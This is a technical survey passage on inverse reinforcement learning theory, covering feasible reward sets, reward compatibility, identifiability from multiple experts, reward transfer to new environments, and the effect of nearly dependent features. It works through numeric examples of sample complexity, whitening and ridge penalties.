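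Their basic algorithm, IRLO, estimates both sets and can check whether a given reward belongs to each in O(HS²A) operations. The expert data only have to include every state the expert can reach, so the number of expert trajectories needed does not depend on ε. If the rarest such state occurs in 1% of trajectories, about 300 trajectories are enough to see it with 95% probability. A pessimistic version, PIRLO, uses more data to guarantee that, with high probability, its smaller set contains only feasible rewards and its larger set contains all of them.

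| Result | How the learner gets data | Order of the sample size, without logarithms of S, A, H and ε |
|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | Queries anywhere | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² transitions |
| Lindner and colleagues | Exploration | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues | Exploration | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed dataset | H⁴S²C*/ε² episodes |
| Lazzati and colleagues | Fixed dataset | At most H⁴SA(S + log(1/δ))log(1/δ)/ε² trajectories, plus enough to see every pair that the behaviour policy reaches |

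These rates are not directly comparable. Only Zhao and colleagues' two results share a measure of error, and one of them covers all policies while the other covers a single policy.

### Why no eigenvalue appears

None of these rates depends on how features relate to each other, because the reward is a table with a separate entry for each state, action and step. This amounts to giving each combination its own feature, and no two of these features are ever active together. The learner estimates transition probabilities and inserts them into the explicit formula, so it never has to invert a feature matrix. Coverage plays a similar role to the smallest eigenvalue, since the data contain the least information about rarely visited combinations.

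The eigenvalue matters again when someone converts a reward table into weights. In the four-option example, a weight error of length 1 along the weak direction changes the rewards of the two small options by √2·q each, in opposite directions, so the reward error has length 2q as a vector of four numbers. A reward error can therefore correspond to a weight error 1/(2q) times as long, a factor of 0.5 at q = 1 and 5 at q = 0.1. If the guarantee instead limits the largest error in any single option, as Metelli and colleagues' does, the factors are 1 and 7.1.

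### How much a perfect observer still does not know

Even with no estimation error, the expert's choice leaves a range of weights. In the four-option example this range is a cone, since multiplying the weights by a positive number changes nothing. An expert who takes (1, 1) must satisfy

w₁ + w₂ ≥ q · |w₁ − w₂|.

The edges of the cone lie at an angle of arctan(1/q) on either side of the direction (1, 1). At q = 1, the cone is 90 degrees wide and contains exactly the weight vectors with no negative entries. At q = 0.1, it is about 169 degrees wide and also includes vectors such as (5, −4), which describe an agent who strongly dislikes the second feature.

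If the expert takes (q, −q), the condition is q(w₁ − w₂) ≥ |w₁ + w₂|, and the cone's edges are at an angle of arctan(q) from (1, −1). The cone is again 90 degrees wide at q = 1, but at q = 0.1 it is only about 11 degrees wide, so the observer knows that w₂/w₁ is between about −1.22 and −0.82.

| Expert's choice at q = 0.1 | Width of the cone | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 169° | 1 |
| (q, −q) | 11° | 0.1 |

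Small ambiguity comes with a small margin here. The expert's option ties with another at an edge of the cone, and all weights in a narrow cone are close to an edge. So the choice that would narrow down the weights most is also the one for which noisy data make it hardest to find any weights that fit.

This depends on the options available. An expert who can choose only between the two small options and takes (q, −q) reveals just that w₁ is at least w₂, so the cone is 180 degrees wide although the margin is only 0.2. A choice of (1, 1) from the full set gives a 169-degree cone, and adding the choice of (q, −q) halves it to 84 degrees.

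### The obstacle in large state spaces

The tabular rates grow with the square of the number of states, which is too fast to be useful for driving or robotics. In ordinary reinforcement learning, linear MDPs with d features avoid this growth because what a learner finds out in one state also applies to others.

This structure does not help estimate the feasible set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove this with a one-step problem that has S states, two actions and a single feature, which equals 1 for action a₁ and 0 for action a₂. If the expert takes a₁ in every state, all weights from 0 to 1 fit. If the expert takes a₂ in just one state, the weight must be at least 0 to explain the other states and at most 0 to explain this one, so only 0 fits. A learner that has not seen the expert's choice in every state cannot tell which case it is in, so it needs at least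 S queries to the expert. For a continuous state space, no finite number is enough.

With only one feature, near dependence between features cannot be the cause. The features constrain the reward and the transitions, but nothing constrains the expert's policy in states the learner has not seen. If the learner knows this policy, the algorithm in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* needs order H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states.

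The example also suggests that the target is too strict. With a weight of 1 and a million equally likely starting states, an expert who takes a₂ in one of them loses a millionth of the possible reward on average. The feasible set excludes this weight, even though it explains the behaviour almost perfectly.

### Reward compatibility

Both papers therefore replace the yes-or-no definition with a measure of how badly a reward fits. The non-compatibility of a reward r is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under r:

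C(r) = max over π of J(π; r) − J(π_E; r),

where J(π; r) is the expected total reward of policy π. The feasible set contains the rewards with C(r) = 0. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a bowl of soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a non-compatibility of only 0.01. A reward of 0 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a non-compatibility of 1. Neither belongs to the feasible set, but the first is clearly a better description of the expert.

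The learner's task is to decide, for any reward that someone proposes, whether C(r) is below a threshold. The algorithm CATY-IRL (short for "compatibility for IRL") does this in two phases:

1. It explores the environment without a reward, until it could estimate the best achievable total for any reward in the class.
2. For each proposed reward, it estimates this best total, subtracts the expert's average total in the demonstrations, and compares the difference with the threshold.

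In linear MDPs, the algorithm estimates the non-compatibility C(r) of every reward r to within ε, using order H³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration. With a threshold of ε, it accepts every feasible reward with high probability, and the rewards it accepts have non-compatibility at most 2ε. With finitely many states and actions, exploration takes order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, and a matching lower bound shows that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For checking only a few given rewards, the S inside the parentheses disappears, because the estimates no longer have to be accurate for all rewards at once.

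Neither the bounds for linear MDPs nor the theorem's stated assumptions involve a smallest eigenvalue. The assumptions only limit the length of each feature vector to 1 and the length of the weights at each step to √d. The eigenvalue's absence makes sense because the algorithm estimates total rewards, not weights. As in feature matching, errors in the expert's feature expectation affect the estimate only through their product with the weights. Conditioning can still matter indirectly, because the weights may have to exceed the length limit for the weak direction to influence behaviour.

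The drawback is that nearly dependent features make very different weights almost equally compatible. For an expert who always takes (1, 1), the weights (0.707, −0.707) have a non-compatibility of 1.41 at q = 1 but only 0.14 at q = 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore exclude them at q = 1 and include them at q = 0.1. If the expert takes (q, −q) at q = 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 for weights of length 1 widens the cone from 11 to 19 degrees. More data cannot undo this widening, because the threshold is part of the definition of the set being estimated.

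Lazzati and colleagues extend the method to experts who fall short of the optimum by an amount in a known range. The non-compatibility of a reward r is then the distance between the expert's shortfall under r and this range, and the rates stay the same. They also treat fixed datasets, but only for finitely many states and actions. For these datasets, the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest positive probability with which the data reach a state-action pair. A version for linear MDPs would need a different definition of coverage, which they leave to future work.

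### Combining imperfect demonstrators

A single imperfect expert generally leaves more rewards possible than an optimal one, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows that several imperfect experts together can leave fewer. The paper assumes that the observer knows an upper bound ε_k on how far each demonstrator k falls short of optimal. The observer keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their bound, so each demonstrator can rule out rewards that the others allow.

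If the bounds are correct, the true reward remains in the set, and adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it. One theorem shows that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than the share of time they spend on new state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. With 50 pairs covered and 20% of the time spent on new ones, the bound must be below 0.004. This threshold looks demanding mainly because each reward is scaled so that its entries add up to 1 over all state–action pairs.

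Two further theorems limit how badly the true optimal policy can do under any remaining reward. The first applies if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal. The second can apply even if no demonstrator or mixture is close to optimal. It requires that, for each reward under which the true optimal policy would do badly, some demonstrator would fall further short of the best policy than that demonstrator's bound allows. The bounds must be nearly exact for this condition to hold, because a loose bound rules out few rewards.

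Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method that pooled all the demonstrations, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The pooled data mostly show demonstrators walking past portals they do not know, so a method that favours frequent behaviour learns a reward under which portals are not worth taking.

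They found a similar difference when they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools correctly. On average, the learned model preferred the optimal answer to a nearly optimal one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method and the 50% that indifference would give.

The theorems assume that the observer knows exactly how often each demonstrator visits every state and takes every action, so they do not include a sample size. In the grid experiment, the observer estimated these frequencies from 100 trajectories per demonstrator. The sets also contain rewards that do not explain the demonstrators' behavior, such as a constant reward. To avoid these, Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators beat a deliberately poor baseline policy by the widest margin, so in practice their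 method still has to select a single reward.

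## Using a learned reward in a different environment

A learned reward may carry over to a new environment, but predicting the expert well in the original environment does not guarantee this. An error in the reward weights may have hardly affected choices in the original environment and still determine them in the new one.

### The same weights, new options

In the four-option example with q = 0.1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's rate gives a standard error of 0.32 for the component of the weights along the weak direction after 1,000 choices by a nearly uniform expert. The reward difference between (q, −q) and (−q, q) is 2√2·q times this component, so its standard error is only 0.09.

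The observer uses the same weights to compare two new options, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their reward difference is 2√2 times the component. With 1,000 training choices at q = 0.1, the standard error of this difference is 0.89. With the same number of choices at q = 1, it would be 0.09. The observer would need 100,000 choices at q = 0.1 to reach that accuracy.

For example, if the true weights are (0.125, −0.125), the observer has a 29% chance of preferring the wrong one of the two small options, and this mistake lowers the reward by 0.05. The chance of a mistake is also 29% for the new pair, because it depends on the same sign, but the mistake lowers the reward by 0.5.

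Villin and colleagues generalize this calculation. A soft-optimal agent that uses the estimated weights ŵ in a new environment falls short of the best policy by about half ‖ŵ − w‖²_K, where K is now the new environment's curvature matrix. They bound this loss by the squared weighted error in the training data times the largest ratio, over all directions, of the new environment's curvature to the training curvature.

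For the new pair of options, this ratio is 2/q², which is 2 at q = 1 and 200 at q = 0.1. The average loss after 1,000 choices is about 0.001 at q = 1 and 0.1 at q = 0.1. For the original four options, the loss is about 0.001 at both values of q, as it is for a new choice between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which involves only the strong direction.

### Two experts and a rank condition

In problems with several states, potential shaping can also make a learned reward fail in a new environment. The shaping term cancels along every trajectory only because it matches the training environment's transition probabilities, so it can change which policy is best when those probabilities differ.

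Cao and colleagues showed that a second expert with the same reward, acting in a sufficiently different environment, can remove this ambiguity. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn their condition into one that an observer can check. As in Belomestny and colleagues' formula, the first expert's policy π₁ gives the reward as τ ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)], with v₁ unknown. The second expert gives the same expression with π₂, v₂, γ₂ and the second environment's average E₂. Setting the two equal removes the reward:

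v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = τ ln π₂(a | s) − τ ln π₁(a | s).

Each state and action gives one such equation. With S states, the unknowns are the 2S values of v₁ and v₂. One degree of freedom, a constant added to the reward, always remains, so the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this linear system has rank 2S − 1.

Sometimes the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes by itself. A bonus for every rainy day then adds the same expected amount to every policy's return, so we cannot tell from any expert's behaviour whether the bonus exists. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any exogenous variable, meaning one that evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state.

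The missing bonus does no harm in a new environment where the agent still cannot influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for success in a particular third environment. It is necessary and sufficient that observing an expert there would rule out no further rewards. To guarantee success across a range of environments, however, the observer must know the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this for any range that includes small changes to the transition probabilities in every direction.

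Rolland and colleagues' Theorem 7 extends the analysis to rewards of the form R = w·φ with d linearly independent features. It adds the d weights to the unknowns and the equations for the first expert's reward to the system. The experts determine the weights exactly if the larger matrix has rank 2S + d. If some combination of the features is constant, the required rank is 2S + d − 1, and the reward is again known only up to a constant. Features help because a shaping term can then cause ambiguity only if it is a weighted sum of the features.

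### Why rank misleads with finite data

The example has one state and a discount factor of zero, and its four options satisfy the condition of Theorem 7 for every q above 0. The matrix has rank 4 at both q = 1 and q = 0.1, but its singular value along the weak direction is 2q. An error of length 0.01 in the estimated log-probabilities can therefore cause a weight error along that direction of 0.005 at q = 1 and 0.05 at q = 0.1.

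Errors in estimated transition probabilities can also make the observer wrongly conclude that two experts determine the reward. Suppose the experts act in the same environment with the same discount factor, so that the second adds no information and the true matrix has rank S. If the observer estimates the transition probabilities separately for each expert, sampling noise makes the two estimates differ, and the estimated matrix will usually have rank 2S − 1, the rank at which the experts would determine the reward.

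Theorem 8 replaces the rank with a number σ, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. (The theorem's statement has "eigenvalue", but the matrix is not square, and the proof uses singular values.) The smallest one is always zero because of the constant. If the estimated transition matrix for each action is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition whenever

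σ > ε · √(2A) · max(γ₁, γ₂),

where A is the number of actions. The proof uses Weyl's inequality, by which an error in a matrix cannot change any singular value by more than the error's own spectral norm. In the example of the two identical environments, σ would be about as small as the noise, so the test would correctly fail.

Rolland and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed for a given ε. Their bound grows as S²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and σ = 0.1, it is about 29 million transitions per action in each environment. Even with that many samples, the theorem guarantees only that exact policies would determine the reward. The observer also has to estimate the policies, and dividing by a small σ magnifies the errors in those estimates too.

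Their experiments give the observer exact policies, so they test the rank conditions and not the amount of data:

- In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the value that the theorem requires.
- On a grid of 100 cells, two experts whose moves went astray at different rates were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Two experts with different discount factors in the same grid were also enough.
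- On a grid with random wind, the wind direction is exogenous and the reward stayed ambiguous. Four experts under different wind distributions were still enough to find the optimal policy under a new distribution.
- In an economic model of a firm's investment, with 400 states and exogenous productivity, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. With three features for output, remaining capital and investment, the larger matrix had its full rank of 803, and the method recovered the weights 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

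In the investment model, output rises with capital, so the two features are probably correlated. The rank would be 803 however strong the correlation, as long as the dependence was not exact.

### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with two states and two actions to show how badly the rank condition can mislead. The expert receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. In the first training environment, actions have no effect. In the second, the only effect is that one action, taken in state 0, raises the probability of staying there by a small amount x.

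The rank condition holds for any x above 0. Yet the opposite reward, −1 in state 1, fits the first expert's behavior perfectly and the second's with an error of order x. For x = 0.01, the second expert takes the action in question about 49.8% of the time, and would take it 50.2% of the time under the opposite reward. An observer would need to see about 49,000 choices in state 0 for this difference to reach two standard errors.

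In a third environment, the agent in state 0 can either stay or move to state 1, which it then never leaves. An agent with the opposite reward mostly stays in state 0, and this costs it 4.81 in discounted total under the true reward. The rewards themselves can add up to at most 10. (The paper's printed transition law is slightly different and would give a loss of about 1.1. The figure of 4.81 matches the environment described here.)

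Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by comparing their shaping terms. In each environment, the terms v(s) − γE[v(s′)] form a subspace of the space of reward tables, with one dimension for each state. The first principal angle between the two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to that first pair. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

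This angle is closely related to the σ of Theorem 8. Replacing each environment's columns with an orthonormal basis of the subspace they span makes the second-smallest singular value of Rolland and colleagues' matrix equal to √2·sin(θ₂/2).

The main theorem starts from a learned reward under which both experts are within ε̂ of optimal. In any environment with the same states and actions, the optimal policy for this reward is then within

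ε = ε̂ / (c₁c₂ sin²(θ₂/2))

of optimal for the true reward. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the problem, and the proof has three steps:

1. Each expert's near-optimality means that the learned reward is close to the true one, apart from a shaping term. The distance is at most √(2ε̂/c₂).
2. The learned reward therefore lies near two subspaces that cross at an angle θ₂. Apart from a constant, its distance from the true reward can exceed the distance in step 1 by a factor of at most 1/sin(θ₂/2).
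3. In a new environment, a reward error of length x costs at most x²/(2c₁).

When the angle is small, making it ten times smaller requires an ε̂ about 100 times smaller. The paper's algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε̂², so it would need 10,000 times as many. If the error shrank like 1/n, as in the fast-rate theorem, 100 times as many would be enough, which is the same factor as for a tenfold reduction in q.

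The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum discounted frequency ν. One way to ensure this is to let trajectories start in any state. The quantity 1/(c₁c₂) is proportional to 1/ν² and, for the usual entropy bonus, grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1−γ). For two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the ratio of ε to ε̂ is about 10¹⁶ with the largest possible ν and θ₂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as a sufficient condition for the worst case.

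A second theorem shows that when a reward is learned from a single expert, the loss in a new environment has one part that shrinks with ε̂ and another proportional to the squared sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More data cannot reduce the second part, but it is small when the transition probabilities change little.

An experiment tested the theory on a grid with two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. The wind pushed the agent one cell further with a probability between 0.01 and 1, and each expert gave between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. Stronger wind increased θ₂. Over 10 runs, it also brought the learned reward closer to the true one and improved the resulting policies in two new environments. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but had the effects of the actions swapped.

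### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

These theorems take a learned reward as given and bound the loss it can cause. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine expert data from a source environment with data from a target environment, where the actions need not be an expert's.

Some methods have the observer assume a reference reward, for instance that giving a patient no treatment has a reward of zero in every state. This selects one reward from all those that fit the expert, without trying to resolve the shaping ambiguity. If the assumption is wrong, the selected reward differs from the true one by a shaping term for the source environment, and more data will not correct the target policy.

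The simplest method estimates the source reward first, then solves the target problem as if this estimate were exact. Any error in solving the source equation therefore passes directly into the target reward. Hao and colleagues' coupled minimax method solves both sets of equations at once, which in effect adds a correction to the target equation that cancels this error to first order. Errors in the estimated source transitions affect both methods equally.

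Their finite-sample theorem bounds the squared error in the target's action values, for n₁ source transitions and n₂ target transitions, by

M₁√(ln(2N₁/δ)/n₁) + M₂√(ln(2N₂/δ)/n₂),

up to a constant factor. N₁ and N₂ count the candidate functions in the two parts of the problem. The bound requires several conditions:

- The candidate functions are finite in number, have bounded values and include the true solutions.
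- The target data cover the states and actions that the optimal target policy reaches.
- The source data cover the states and actions that the reference policy reaches in the source environment.
- The source data also cover what the optimal target policy reaches in the target environment.

The main analysis also treats the expert's policy as known. M₁ and M₂ grow as the coverage gets worse.

If the optimal policy takes every action with some minimum probability, the shortfall of the resulting policy is proportional to the square root of this bound. The shortfall therefore shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The simpler method has a bound of the same order, so the theoretical argument for coupling is the first-order cancellation, not a faster rate.

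Hao and colleagues compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a low target temperature, coupling reduced the squared error in the action values from 5.4 to 3.2 and in the state values from 83 to 6.7. The policy's shortfall fell only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.168.

### Ambiguity from shaping and ambiguity from features

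The four-option example has only one state, so shaping can only add a constant, and the error of 0.89 comes entirely from the features. An observer who ignored the features and estimated a separate reward for each option would do about equally well at q = 1 and q = 0.1, but would have no estimate for the new option, (1, −1). Using the features makes it possible to predict that option's reward, but the prediction is inaccurate when the features are nearly dependent.

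The tabular theorems avoid this problem by assuming that all environments have the same states and actions. The 2024 theorem's coverage assumption also rules out adding the new options to the training environment as states that the agent never reaches. The coverage assumption is necessary for a tabular reward because changing the reward of a state the agent never reaches does not change the agent's behaviour.

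*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes the corresponding problem for features. The feature differences that the available trajectories can produce limit what a learner can find out. In the paper's example, two gridworlds have the same two features but different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first gridworld does not rule out weights that fail in the second, while a reward learned in the second works in both.

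A feature can itself be a shaping term. One example in route choice is the reduction in distance to the destination at each step. Without discounting, this feature adds up to the same total on every completed trip from a given starting point, so completed trips contain no information about its weight. The weight would still matter in a new environment where drivers can give up halfway.

| Result | Ambiguity from shaping | Ambiguity from features | Main requirement |
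|---|---|---|---|
| Rolland and colleagues, rank condition | Present or absent | Not covered | Exact policies |
| Rolland and colleagues, Theorem 7 | Present or absent | Present or absent | Exact policies |
| Rolland and colleagues, Theorem 8 | Certifies absence with estimated transitions | Not covered | Exact policies |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, principal angles | Measured by θ₂ | Not covered | Every policy visits every state |
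| Hao and colleagues | Removed by assumption | Not covered | Source data cover the target policy |
| Villin and colleagues | Measured by curvature | Measured by curvature | Enough data in every learnable direction |

Villin and colleagues' bound applies to both kinds because the curvature matrix measures how much each combination of weights affects behaviour, whatever the reason. For directions that no training environment covers, their theorem adds a bias proportional to the new environment's curvature in those directions. At q = 0, the choice between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) depends entirely on such a direction, so more data does not reduce the loss.

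Their experiments show that the dynamics can have a large effect. In random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, they learned a reward from 100 demonstrations in a single environment and tested it in 1,000 new ones. The worst shortfall averaged 0.18, compared with 0.15 for a policy copied by behavioural cloning, so the learned reward transferred slightly worse than the policy. Spreading the 100 demonstrations evenly over ten strongly differing environments reduced the shortfall to 0.03, and choosing the most informative environments reduced it slightly further.

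## Whitening, penalties and better-chosen demonstrations

Demonstrations from several environments can supply information that one environment lacks, but they are often difficult or impossible to get. It is easier to change the features so that they are no longer nearly dependent, or to add a penalty that limits how far the weights can move along the weak direction.

### Changing the features

Suppose an observer replaces the features φ with φ̃ = Mφ, where M is an invertible matrix. Every weight vector w then has a counterpart w̃ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w that gives the same reward, because

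w̃·φ̃ = wᵀM⁻¹Mφ = w·φ.

The set of possible rewards stays the same, and so do the choice probabilities under each reward and the trajectory divergence between expert and learner. The curvature matrix K becomes MKMᵀ, and an error u in the weights becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹u. The squared weighted error is therefore

uᵀM⁻¹ · MKMᵀ · (Mᵀ)⁻¹u = uᵀKu,

exactly as before. If nothing limits the size of the weights, maximum likelihood also returns the same reward from the same data.

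Whitening means choosing M = K^(−1/2), which turns the curvature matrix into the identity. For a nearly uniform expert in the four-option example, this leaves the strong direction alone and stretches the weak one by a factor of 1/q. The options (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so whitening turns the q = 0.1 menu into the q = 1 menu. After 1,000 choices at q = 0.1, the two descriptions of the same problem compare as follows:

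| Quantity | Original features | Whitened features |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.01 | 1 |
| Squared error in the weights | 0.101 | 0.002 |
| Squared weighted error | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| L1 margin if the expert takes (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Do weights (5, −4) satisfy a length limit of 1? | No | Yes |

The whitened weights are easy to learn, but they apply to different features. Converting them back to weights on the original features divides their weak component by 0.1, which raises its standard error from 0.032 to 0.32, the same as without whitening. Whitening does not improve predictions for new options either. The option (1, −1) has whitened features (10, −10), so the estimated reward difference between it and (−1, 1) still has a standard error of 0.89.

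Whitening does improve one theorem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast-rate bound needs at least 118,000 choices at q = 0.1 but only 1,200 at q = 1. Whitening turns the first problem into the second, and the estimated reward is the same in both sets of features unless a limit on the weights prevents this. The guarantee therefore also holds from 1,200 choices at q = 0.1, even if the features are never whitened in practice. Whitening does not improve the bound for the driver who takes a hilly detour on 1% of trips. It multiplies that single feature by about 10, which raises the eigenvalue by a factor of 100 but also makes the largest feature advantage 10 times larger. The two changes cancel in the minimum sample size because the difficulty is not an artifact of feature scaling.

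The tenfold increase in the L1 margin, by contrast, does not reduce the number of times the options' features must be measured. On its own, it would cut that number by a factor of 100, but whitening also stretches the measurement noise along the weak direction by a factor of 10, which cancels the saving. Hoeffding's inequality still gives a requirement of about 18,500 measurements of each option.

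Limits on the size of the weights cause a subtler problem. The weights (5, −4) have length 6.4, but their whitened counterpart, (0.95, 0.05), has length 0.95, so a theorem that assumes weights of length at most 1 covers different agents depending on how the designer writes the features. Neu and Szepesvári (2012) raise this objection to Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*. They show that if the learner has the scale of the features wrong, a policy whose feature expectation is within ε of the expert's can perform arbitrarily worse than the expert. The theorem still holds, because rescaling the features in this way makes the true weights too large for its assumptions. But a designer who does not know the weights can hardly check whether they are small enough.

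### Whitening as a way to compute faster

Near dependence among features also slows the search for the best weights. With curvature eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, a gradient step of size 1 removes all of the error along the strong direction but only 1% of the error along the weak one. Shrinking the weak error tenfold takes about 230 steps. With whitened features, a single step would remove both errors if the loss were exactly quadratic.

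Neu and Szepesvári get a similar benefit from natural gradients, which measure the length of a step by how much it changes the policy, not the weights. With very small steps, the learner passes through the same policies whichever equivalent features the designer picks. They tested this on grids of 100 cells with five features, which they multiplied by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1. Each new feature contains roughly half the sum of the old ones, so the new features tend to be strongly correlated.

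After the transformation, the natural-gradient method's average error, a squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, fell from 0.005 to a printed value of 0. Plain gradient descent eventually reached good solutions, but its error rose from 0.001 to 0.026. The error of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm rose from 0.047 to 0.070. That increase is hard to interpret on its own, because the standard deviation on the original features was 0.15, but Neu and Szepesvári's learning curves also show the algorithm doing much worse on the transformed features.

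### Dropping a feature

An observer who drops one of two nearly dependent features has one fewer weight to estimate, but the estimate of the remaining feature's weight is biased because it includes most of the dropped feature's weight. In the four-option example at q = 0.1, if the observer drops the second feature, a nearly uniform expert with weights (w₁, w₂) appears to have a weight of about w₁ + 0.98w₂ on the first.

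After 1,000 choices, the average squared weighted error with both features is 0.002. With the first feature alone, it is about 0.001 + 0.02w₂², where w₂ is the second feature's true weight. Dropping the second feature helps if w₂ is below 0.22, which is also the standard error of its estimate. Dropping it lowers the error to 0.0012 when w₂ = 0.1 and raises it to 0.006 when w₂ = 0.5. The threshold shrinks like 1/√n as the number of choices, n, grows.

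A new environment can expose the bias. Suppose the expert has weights (0, 0.1), so it cares only about the second feature. The observer who dropped that feature infers a weight of about 0.1 on the first. This hardly matters on the original menu. But if the choice is between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the observer predicts that the expert prefers (1, −1), when it actually prefers (−1, 1). More data makes the observer more certain of this prediction.

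Qu and colleagues automate the choice between sets of features. For each candidate set, their method finds the weights that bring the expert's estimated policy gradient closest to zero, then adds a penalty for the complexity of the set. In the linear case, this penalty is proportional to the sum of the features' largest sizes, divided by the square root of the number of trajectories. It discourages large sets of features but does not depend on how correlated the features are. A near-copy of an existing feature adds as much to the penalty as an independent feature of the same size, and rescaling a feature changes the penalty.

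### Adding a penalty

A ridge penalty keeps all the features but pulls the weights towards zero. The observer adds (α/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, it is approximately (λ/2)(x − x̂)², where x̂ is the estimate without a penalty. Adding (α/2)x² moves the minimum to λx̂/(λ + α). By the large-sample theory that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour review, x̂ is approximately normal. Its mean is the true component v, and with deterministic dynamics and a temperature of 1 its variance is 1/(λn). The expected squared error of the penalized estimate is therefore

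λ/(n(λ + α)²) + α²v²/(λ + α)².

The first term is variance, which the penalty reduces, and the second is squared bias, which it adds. For the weak direction at q = 0.1, λ is 0.01. With n = 1,000, the squared errors are:

| True weak component | No penalty | α = 0.01 | Best possible α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.009 (α = 0.1) |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.09 (α = 0.001) |

The best α is 1/(nv²), which the observer cannot compute without knowing v. A penalty of 0.01 helps if v is below about 0.55 and hurts otherwise, as it does for weights (1, 0), whose weak component v is 0.71. The penalty barely affects the strong direction, because the eigenvalue there is 100 times larger than α.

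The penalty is more useful when the environment adds noise. When the coin flip moves the feature return along the weak direction, the min-max estimate has a squared error of about 10 without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the error is 2.5 + 0.25v², which is lower for any v below about 5.5.

In Bayesian terms, the penalized estimate is the most probable weight vector for an observer whose prior belief about the weights is a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance 1/(αn) in every direction. For α = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.32. A true component of 0.1 fits this prior well, while a component of 1 is more than three standard deviations from zero. To keep the same prior as data come in, the observer should reduce α in proportion to 1/n. If α stays at 0.01, the estimate of the weak component remains half its true size however many choices the observer sees.

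A ridge penalty, like a limit on length, depends on how the designer writes the features. In whitened features both eigenvalues are 1, so a penalty of 0.01 shrinks each component by only 1%. In the original features, the squared error along the weak direction is then 0.098, almost the same as with no penalty. Whitening first therefore removes nearly all the benefit of the penalty, which came from assuming moderate weights on the original features. If those features have natural units and the designer has reason to expect moderate weights on them, penalizing those weights directly makes more sense.

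### Ten better choices

When the expert chooses nearly uniformly, each choice from the four options adds q² to the curvature along the weak direction. A thousand choices at q = 0.1 therefore add 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, the same as ten choices at q = 1. Adding ten choices at q = 1 to the thousand at q = 0.1 halves the squared error along the weak direction, from 0.10 to 0.05. Five choices between only (1, −1) and (−1, 1) could replace those ten, since each adds 2 to the curvature.

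The ridge penalty in the table also adds 10 to the curvature. It works like ten invented choices from the q = 1 menu in which the expert showed no preference. Ten real choices from that menu add as much information without assuming that the expert has no preference, provided the expert has the same weights and temperature on both menus.

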